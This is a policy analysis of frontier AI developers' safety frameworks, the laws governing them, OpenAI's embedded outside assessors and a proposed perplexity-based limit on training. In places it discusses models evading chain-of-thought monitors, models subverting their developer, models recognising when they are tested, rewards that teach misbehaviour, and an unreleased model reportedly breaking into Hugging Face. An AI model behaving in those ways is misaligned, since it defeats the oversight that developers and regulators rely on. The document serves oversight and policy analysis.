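Smaller companies have written some of the best individual provisions. A developer other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI received the highest score on 24 of the 65 criteria. G42 promises a yearly outside audit of its compliance and has a governance board that includes its head of technology risk and its general counsel. Naver plans to evaluate its models every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, which is similar to the compute-multiple rules that larger developers have abandoned. NVIDIA promises regular safety drills and scores hazards by likelihood, severity and how easy they are to observe.

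These promises are easier to make for companies whose models are far from any dangerous threshold. An annual auditor, for example, is unlikely to find a reason to delay their products. Some of the smaller frameworks also cover different dangers. Cohere concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, and leaves out AI systems that replicate themselves because it considers the research on them immature.

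The three Chinese companies in the July 2026 index, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, had no published framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received D- instead of F partly because they have dedicated safety teams. Chinese developers are also subject to binding rules on content labelling and incident reporting, and to voluntary national standards for managing risk. The December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) concluded that these gave Chinese firms stronger basic accountability than Western ones on some indicators. However, labelling rules do not specify when a company should stop training. The July index says that a company building highly advanced AI shows "complete passivity" if it leaves the matter entirely to the government.

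The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, published a framework of the Western type in July 2025 with Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy. The framework uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risks. It does not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba. None of the three comparisons includes it, so a reader who sees only the scores would underestimate how much Chinese researchers have written on the subject.

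Having no framework isn't peculiar to China. Mistral, the leading French developer, signed the Seoul commitments and came last in the index.

### Did the companies do what they wrote?

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a framework. Twenty had signed by December 2025, and twelve of them had published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, names six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

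The promises inside a framework are much harder to check. The clearest known failure concerns xAI, which released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document that normally reports a model's evaluation results, although it had committed to sharing such results. xAI's draft framework had also set specific capability thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. xAI removed the thresholds from the final version, which it released in August 2025, though it could argue that the draft was not binding.

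OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026 is more ambiguous. OpenAI restricted only some of the work, which on a strict reading may have broken its own rule about halting development. But the rule arguably did not apply until OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, which it had not yet done. To settle the question, an outsider would need to know which work continued on which day, and which safeguards existed by then.

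The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessments of compliance remain limited because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standard external audit exists. It also cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines whether companies kept their promises to the US government.

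The *AI Safety Index* grades companies' frameworks separately from the evaluations they have actually carried out. OpenAI came first on evaluations, largely because it tests for more kinds of risk and uses more outside testers. But it disclosed that some external testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use, and no company had run controlled trials of how much its current flagship model helps people cause harm. The Future of Life Institute must assume that company reports are truthful, since it cannot inspect the tests itself.

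### Does a high score predict safer conduct?

Stelling and colleagues, who graded the frameworks, argue that comparison shows which commitments are feasible, because a company can hardly call annual audits impractical when a competitor has promised them. They also expect public scores to put pressure on companies that care about recruits and regulators. Precise promises also make it easier to notice when a company breaks or weakens them. These arguments don't depend on the highest-scoring company being the safest today. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) similarly notes that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

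The index allows a rough test of the stronger claim, because it also grades "current harms", a domain covering safety benchmarks, reported incidents, privacy and military use. With the letter grades converted to numbers, the correlation between companies' grades for frameworks and for current harms is about 0.7. But that correlation comes almost entirely from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which did relatively well on both. Among the other six companies it is about 0.1. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, which have no framework, each received a C- for current harms, while Meta received a D- and xAI an F. Nine companies are too few to prove much. Some of the same experts may also have graded both domains, and current harms are a poor guide to catastrophic ones.

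The evidence from 2026 is not much clearer. The two developers that paused training, Anthropic and OpenAI, also had the two highest-scoring frameworks, but few of their pauses resulted from a written rule. A cautious company may be more likely both to write a detailed framework and to pause training when something goes wrong.

The companies also have reasonable objections to the rubrics. If Anthropic is right that nobody can yet specify tests and safeguards far in advance, a rubric that rewards detailed advance rules may reward false precision. Anthropic also argues, according to GovAI, that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. A strict framework could therefore score highly while making the company's own judgements less honest.

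A strict rule does give a company an incentive not to admit that a model is dangerous, but that is also an argument for having someone outside the company make the judgement. Removing the rule makes the admission easier, partly because the admission then obliges the company to do less.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, has also warned that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if competitors continue with weaker safeguards. The reviewers for the July index drew the opposite lesson from competition. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pause commitments, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. If every company sets its standards by the others', one that lowers its standards gives the rest a reason to follow. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges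 even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the report as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

A high score is therefore better evidence that outsiders could detect a broken commitment than that the company will keep its commitments. Being able to detect a broken commitment is still useful. The xAI case became known only because the company had written down its thresholds and its promise to publish, whereas a developer with no framework could have released the same model without breaking any promise.

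## What do laws and outside assessors add?

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce their risks, and a Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Both laws let developers choose most of their own capability thresholds.

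### A fixed line instead of a multiple

A company must test its models again when compute grows by a set multiple, whereas the laws use a fixed total to determine which models and developers they cover. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

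A model can cross a legal compute threshold without triggering a company's testing rule. When the developer in the earlier example expanded only its reinforcement learning, its total training compute rose from 6.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That increase was too small to require a test under any of the old company multiples, but the new model crosses the EU threshold because the AI Act counts all training compute. SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

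A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year as training runs grow. Suppose six developers' largest runs use 5 × 10²⁶, 2 × 10²⁶, 6 × 10²⁵, 3 × 10²⁵, 3 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁴ FLOP, and each developer increases its compute fivefold a year, the growth rate Epoch AI estimates for frontier models.

| | Runs above 10²⁵ FLOP (EU) | Runs above 10²⁶ FLOP (California) |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 4 | 2 |
| After one year | 5 | 4 |
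| After two years | 6 | 4 |
| After three years | 6 | 6 |

More generally, a developer whose runs are r times smaller than the largest ones crosses a given line

t = ln r / ln 5

years after the leader does. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute is therefore less than three years behind. A 4x rule applied to the same physical compute would require a test from each of the six developers about every ten months, however large or small their models were.

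A fixed compute threshold will eventually cover models that nobody considers dangerous. California's revenue condition limits the burden on small companies, and the AI Act lets a developer argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite its size. A fixed threshold can also miss dangerous models. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, then after about two years a developer can do with 10²⁵ FLOP what once took 10²⁶, and stay below California's threshold. The European Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, while California asks a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year from 2027.

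### What a framework must contain

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it handles a list of subjects. The main ones are:

- the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards it applies as a result;
- how it reviews its assessments and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
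- how it secures unreleased model weights and responds to serious safety incidents;
- how it manages risks from internal use, including a model evading oversight;
- how it makes sure that staff follow the framework, and when it will update it.

The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use, every three months by default. These summaries cover a danger that most of the companies' own publication rules barely address. But the law doesn't require an outside audit, so a company could satisfy the item on third parties by describing a very modest role for them.

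The EU Code requires more detail about decisions. A signatory must define levels of risk, explain why it considers a given level acceptable, and describe the safeguards each level would require. It must also estimate when its models will reach the next level. It is generally expected to have independent outside evaluators test a model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory can't find anyone qualified.

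The Code also requires signatories to set *trigger points* between full assessments, at which they run lighter evaluations such as automated tests. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or the tools a model can use. A developer could therefore bring back a compute multiple in its EU framework, and could add one for inference compute, which the old rules did not cover.

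OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has less specific triggers. OpenAI may run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model, or when it has reason to believe a model's risks have materially changed. The second trigger has the same weakness as most current company rules, because OpenAI has to suspect a change before it looks for one. For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the report it gives regulators. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

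The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but the AI Act's duties still apply to Meta. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the law's heaviest duties.

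New York and Illinois add to these rules. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows the Californian model but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. SB 315 in Illinois provides for annual independent audits from 2028, which would fill the largest gap in the Californian approach.

### Why companies keep two documents

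OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and a Frontier Governance Framework, and Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate compliance framework. The companies mainly explain this by saying that the laws and their own policies cover different things. Anthropic wants to keep its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. It also uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, while SB 53 defines the term with specific numbers.

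The difference is large at OpenAI, whose legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI's own policy, the Preparedness Framework, starts much higher, at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. The legal document also applies only to models that the laws cover. The Preparedness Framework has no compute threshold, so OpenAI can use it for a small but dangerous model.

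The law has made OpenAI write about some risks that its own policy treats as research topics, but this has not always produced a usable threshold. The Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers for loss of control. A model reaches the second if it can match a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. It has set no numbered tiers for harmful manipulation, which the Code also covers, and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

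Anthropic can change almost anything in its voluntary policy, and no regulator has to agree. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promises to publish the new version by the day it takes effect, with a record of what changed.

In a compliance framework, a company cannot drop a subject that the law requires or redefine who is covered. It can still revise its risk tiers, tests and safeguards, as long as the result complies with the law and it explains material changes. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to its compliance framework. The company presents material changes to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for compliance in the EU. It then has 30 days to publish the changes and its reasons, so the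 public could learn of them a month late. Anthropic has promised no delay in publishing changes to its voluntary framework.

More importantly, California can penalise a large developer for failing to follow its published compliance framework. Breaking a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy carries much less legal risk, although SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Companies therefore have a reason to put their firmest promises in the voluntary document and keep the legal one flexible. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is consistent with this, as it says that the company "may solicit" advice from outside experts and "may" run lighter evaluations "from time to time".

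A single document would be easier for outsiders to follow, but it might be less ambitious because lawyers would worry about every experimental commitment. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Keeping such practices in a voluntary document is reasonable if the company follows them, but outsiders need a way to check whether it does.

### The assessors inside OpenAI

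On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that will examine its models and safeguards from the inside. Apollo Research and METR had worked with the company before. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the analysis of a model's internal workings instead of only its answers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the work also supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement it signed in September.

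| Assessor | What it examines | Planned scale | What it plans to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer, and whether monitors could detect it | Six people for four months | Two reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Not public | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | One run at first | Findings, after redaction |
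| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks from early December | A report on released models only |

OpenAI offers the assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, model snapshots and monitoring records. An outside tester who can only send questions to a finished model can see whether it misbehaves in a test. With training records, Apollo can also check whether a reward taught the model to misbehave, and OpenAI can correct any such reward before the next run.

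This is also far more time than outsiders had after the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement was significantly worse than their own. That is 18 person-days on site, compared with about 500 for six people working full time for four months.

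Each project is narrow in scope, however. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the selected run and the access it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. A second METR study, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on agreement about its scope. Transluce may see a handful of models, including at least one used only inside the company, and can read their raw chains of thought. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the arrangement is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

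OpenAI also controls much of the contact with staff. Apollo can speak to employees OpenAI has approved, and can suggest others. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an unapproved employee approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule will probably discourage the people with the most awkward information. thezvi points out that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in work with outsiders, which may make others even more cautious.

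### What the assessors may publish

Apollo's publication terms are fairly strong in one respect, because OpenAI cannot ask it to remove a finding simply for being unfavourable. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo may report the refusal, according to the announcement quoted by thezvi. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

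UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports similar terms for access. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because it looks bad. That promise is hard to enforce because many embarrassing documents could also be described as security risks. An assessor that can list its refused requests at least gives readers some idea of what was withheld, and Transluce plans to publish such a list.

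Transluce faces a more serious restriction. It controls the text of its report, subject to OpenAI's redactions, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so this rule would have barred Transluce from publishing its results on it. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, so OpenAI's directors should see any warning, but employees, competitors and legislators might not.

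Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's September principles for assessors had already included a period to fix problems before findings were published. Security researchers commonly grant such a delay for software flaws because early publication would help attackers. The case for delay is weaker when the finding is that training has taught a model to deceive, since an attacker can do little with that knowledge and other developers may be making the same mistake.

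### Who pays, and who chooses the assessors?

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are legitimate concerns for a company that must protect its model weights, but approving individual assessors also lets it avoid those it finds difficult.

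Goodfire is the least independent. Its main job is to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and repair training runs. thezvi, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He compares its role to contract work. Such work may improve safety more than a critical report would, but the public should not count it as a check on OpenAI.

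Anthropic's policy has stricter written rules for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. The reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its revenue and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The people working on the review, and their managers, cannot have financial interests in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone who works there. Both management and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

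### What Anthropic's reviewers see

Under Anthropic's policy, a reviewer examines the company's finished argument about risk. Anthropic gives the reviewer the Risk Report, redacted only as needed to obey the law or protect the company's legal rights, and expects to answer follow-up questions. The reviewer then publishes an opinion on the reasoning, the level of risk and whether Anthropic removed too much from the public version. Anthropic requires the reviewer to protect confidential information but does not otherwise restrict criticism, including criticism of its own conduct.

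OpenAI's assessors can examine training records and run experiments, so they are better placed to find something the company has missed. Anthropic's reviewers are better placed to judge the company's overall case, because they see the whole report rather than one training run or set of tests. But a reviewer who relies on the report may never learn about evidence that Anthropic left out. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could help find that evidence if they get the access the company has promised.

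Anthropic must arrange a full review only if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the report's public version also omits information that an outside safety researcher would consider important. A model that crossed only the biological weapons thresholds would not require a review. The Trust can request one at any time, and Anthropic says it is working towards making reviews a regular practice.

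About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. None of OpenAI's four assessments has this purpose, as thezvi notes. Anthropic's check would show whether it published a report on time, but not whether the report was right.

### Can an assessor stop anything?

Transluce's terms give it no power to halt a training run or block a release. If it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. The other three assessors' job is also to investigate and report, and OpenAI's leaders decide what to do.

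An assessor could still cause a pause indirectly. If METR found that the monitors had missed a serious kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI would have to explain why this neither invalidated its safety case nor triggered its plan for pausing the affected runs. The finding would therefore have more force than an ordinary research paper, but only if OpenAI agreed that the problem was serious enough.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. Outside reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so their comments may arrive after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to complete outside reviews before the board's review. The board and the Trust get a veto only when Anthropic's case for proceeding depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models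 already create much of the risk.

Most of the criticism of OpenAI's programme concerns access. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers and OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that a company with so much control over an investigation cannot call it independent.

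OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It plans a second project with Transluce in early 2027, which would last about eight weeks and give broader access. Some critics welcome the programme. Nathan Calvin called the collaborations a reasonable first step, and thezvi thought the four organisations were well chosen. But they object to treating this pilot as the fulfilment of Altman's promise. They are right about that, since Transluce itself says that its access falls short.

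Apollo initially called the pilot an ambitious first step, but it may be losing confidence in it. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo considered OpenAI's limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, reportedly said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If so, Apollo may be unable to say whether OpenAI's models would subvert their developer, and a report that finds no problem would be weak evidence that none exists.

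If assessors had a veto, they would need to be right about complicated models after a few weeks' work, and companies would have a stronger reason to choose lenient assessors. A government can more easily justify having a veto because it does not need the developer's permission to investigate. The AI Act allows the European Commission to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. This power applies to what the developer makes available in Europe, so it would not directly stop a training run in California.

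California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can impose costs that an assessor cannot, but this one followed the incidents. The assessors have a better chance of finding the next problem early, if OpenAI lets them look in the right place.

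## Could all developers use the same limit?

A developer that waits at its own capability threshold usually cannot tell whether its rivals are waiting at theirs. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. OpenAI gave its September pause as an example and said the pause came at a "real competitive cost".

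How hard it is to agree on a shared limit depends on what the developers want. Suppose two equally advanced developers would each wait for better safeguards if the other did too. Each may still continue because it suspects the other is doing so. In that case, trustworthy figures on both companies' progress might be enough for them to wait. But if each would rather continue whatever the other does, because a lead is worth so much, better information won't change their decisions and somebody has to enforce the limit. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a shared measurement, which mainly helps developers that are willing to wait. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for laws that would also bind developers that are unwilling to.

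### A score for the pretrained model

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the company's proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. He wants developers to compare their models by log-perplexity, the prediction error also used to estimate effective compute. They would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect.

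To measure log-perplexity, a tester takes a text that the model has not seen in training and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

N is the number of tokens, and p₁ to p_N are the probabilities. If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4, L is about 0.80. A perfect predictor would have an L of zero. Perplexity is e^L, here about 2.2, so the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely options.

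OpenAI published the following scores. The last column, e^(−L), is the typical probability the model gives to the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as developers usually do for training loss.

| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation | 37% |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
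| Below 0.8 | New abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics | Above 45% |
| About 0.76 | A model that began solving open mathematical problems | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further new abilities, not yet known | 50 to 51% |

With base-two logarithms, the same scores would mean probabilities of about 50 to 62 percent, so a shared standard would have to specify the unit. The scores also depend on the text used. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that this text comes from OpenAI's internal codebase. Code is more repetitive than prose, so these scores aren't comparable to a model's error on ordinary web pages.

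These small differences in loss add up because they apply to every token. On a 100-token passage, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the correct text a probability about three million times higher than a model with a loss of 0.91 does.

The rest of OpenAI's chart is less smooth than this list suggests. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who publishes as thezvi, points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that GPT-4.5 scored about the same as GPT-5.5. Scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Perplexity dropped sharply from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and again with OpenAI's next internal model.

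Pachocki's explanation is that pretraining creates abilities, which prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then bring out. His best evidence is from mathematics. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and that answers began arriving one after another once it upgraded to the model at about 0.76. This is stronger evidence than an explanation devised afterwards, because OpenAI was already posing the problems before the upgrade. But OpenAI may also have improved the model's later training in the same period, and the chart can't be used to separate the effect of that training from the effect of pretraining.

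Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. A developer can therefore use the score to tell when a model may gain unfamiliar abilities, but not to identify them.

### Why the first limit would depend on monitoring

Pachocki expects today's methods of checking a model's alignment, such as reading its chain of thought, to get worse as models improve, partly because models will more often recognise that someone is testing or training them. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports a similar warning from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said advanced models may do more of their computation without writing it out.

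Perplexity is plausibly connected to this problem. A model with lower perplexity predicts the next token more accurately in a single step, so it may need fewer written steps to solve the same task. Its monitors would then have less to read as the model became more capable.

Pachocki therefore wants developers to stop at the first limit until monitoring reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Further limits would follow, each with its own conditions. He thinks this is urgent because AI systems might find a series of fundamental improvements to pretraining "as soon as 2027". OpenAI's loss already fell steeply in 2026, although the company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute. Pachocki expects AI to speed up safety research too, but probably not enough to keep pace.

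The milestone is the vaguest part of the proposal. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that Pachocki left the milestone undefined and named neither a way to measure it nor anyone to confirm that developers had reached it. A "successor" could be a promising prototype or a monitor that catches nearly all misbehaviour, and years of work might separate the two. Developers could make the milestone usable by specifying what share of deliberately planted misbehaviour the monitors must catch and what rate of false alarms is acceptable.

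### Can developers compare their scores?

Developers use different *tokenizers*, the programs that cut text into tokens before a model reads it. Suppose two models give the same 1,000-byte file the same probability, with a total loss of 240. If one tokenizer cuts the file into 300 tokens and the other into 250, the first model's loss per token is 240/300, or 0.80, and the second's is 240/250, or 0.96. The first model then looks close to the frontier, while the second looks like GPT-3.5.

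This obstacle is probably the easiest to remove, though O'Shei (2026) treats it as a serious practical one in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*. If testers divide the total loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens, both models score 0.24.

The same effect may distort OpenAI's own chart. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart does not correct for it. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually produces fewer and longer tokens, each harder to predict. If OpenAI made no correction, its later models look worse than they are, and the tokenizer change explains some of the apparent standstill after GPT-4.

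Choosing the text is a harder problem. A rival's model that has never seen anything like OpenAI's internal code would do worse on it than an equally capable OpenAI model. OpenAI is also unlikely to give competitors that code for testing. Pachocki acknowledges the difficulty and believes that developers could find comparable measures if they committed to transparency. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) offers a precedent for a broad common test, having measured how well language models fit text from 546 domains.

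However, a public test would not be enough for a limit. Developers normally want their models to score well, but a perplexity limit would give them a reason to want worse scores. A company that knew what kind of text was in the test could leave that kind out of its pretraining data, and its model would score poorly while remaining just as dangerous in other areas. The test text would need to be varied, secret and regularly replaced, so someone other than the developers should keep it.

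Mowshowitz argues that scores need not be comparable across companies at first, because the trend within one company's models is already informative. He is right about publication, since a company could report its trend now and outsiders would learn whether its progress was speeding up. But developers could use the same limit only if their scores were on the same scale.

### What the score leaves out

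Chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity, as Pachocki himself points out in a list of caveats quoted in Mint's *Explained*. For example, a limit of 0.8 would not have restricted GPT-5.2, despite years of progress in reasoning and reinforcement learning since GPT-4.

A company that reached the limit would probably move its compute into those later stages of training. This would have some benefit, because monitors can read the reasoning of a model that improves by reasoning in writing, and they may have nothing similar to read when a model improves at predicting the next token. But the benefit lasts only while the written reasoning remains honest, and developers would still need capability thresholds for what the finished model can do. Pachocki allows for this by also proposing limits based on "other measurements", though he does not specify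 them.

O'Shei's broader objection is that perplexity cannot be used to predict what an agent will do with access to real systems. He would instead test whether agents complete tasks and respect access limits in isolated environments. Pachocki agrees that the score does not correspond directly to a useful task, but defends it as a warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. The two approaches complement each other fairly well, since O'Shei's tests cover known dangers.

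Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that a simple formula could predict accuracy on several popular benchmarks directly from the training budget, provided the ratio of training text to model size stayed fixed. This weakens the case for relying on loss alone, because developers may be able to forecast familiar skills directly. The result does not help with abilities that have no benchmark yet, which are the ones that worry Pachocki.

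Another difficulty is that nobody knows the lowest possible score, which is L₀ in the scaling law used earlier to calculate effective compute. Small gains become more significant as a model approaches this floor. Suppose the exponent b is 0.15 and a model improves from 0.76 to 0.69. The required growth in effective compute is

K = [(0.76 − L₀) / (0.69 − L₀)]^(1/0.15)

K is about 4 if the floor L₀ is 0.40 and about 46 if it is 0.60. Developers agreeing to the same limit would therefore not know whether it was one ordinary step away or several years of compute growth away. They would also have to place later limits closer and closer together.

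### Is the curve real, and who could check it?

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about AI scaling, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but says OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

A small sample matters more for a limit than for a trend. As an invented example, suppose that the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5 and the test contains 10,000 independent tokens. The standard error of the average is

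1.5 / √10,000 = 0.015

The window in which Pachocki expects new abilities is only 0.02 wide, so the test could easily place a model on the wrong side of it. With a million tokens, the error falls to 0.0015. When two models are tested on the same text, much of the error affects both equally, so OpenAI's ranking of its models is more reliable than the exact scores, which a common limit depends on.

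Contamination could also change the shape of the curve. Public code written later may resemble the files in OpenAI's test, and a newer model trained on that code would predict the files better. This is hard for outsiders to judge because the test files are private.

OpenAI measured its own models on its own text, and no outsider can repeat the test. But such results would be technically easy to verify. Running a model takes about two FLOP per weight for each token, so testing a model with a trillion weights on 10 million tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. An evaluator would need a sealed set of texts and temporary access to the pretrained model. The assessors now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic could do this if the companies agreed, and the evaluator could publish the score without revealing how the company achieved it.

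### A limit on loss or on compute?

A compute limit, like California's fixed threshold, loosens as algorithms improve, because the same compute then produces a more capable model. A perplexity limit doesn't loosen in this way, because a developer with a more efficient method reaches it with less compute.

For this reason Tenobrus, who works at METR but was posting in a personal capacity, thought perplexity was a much better measure for pacing than compute alone, while doubting that it was exactly the right one. Some older evidence also supports using perplexity, which predicted the behaviour of earlier, smaller language models better than model size or training compute did.

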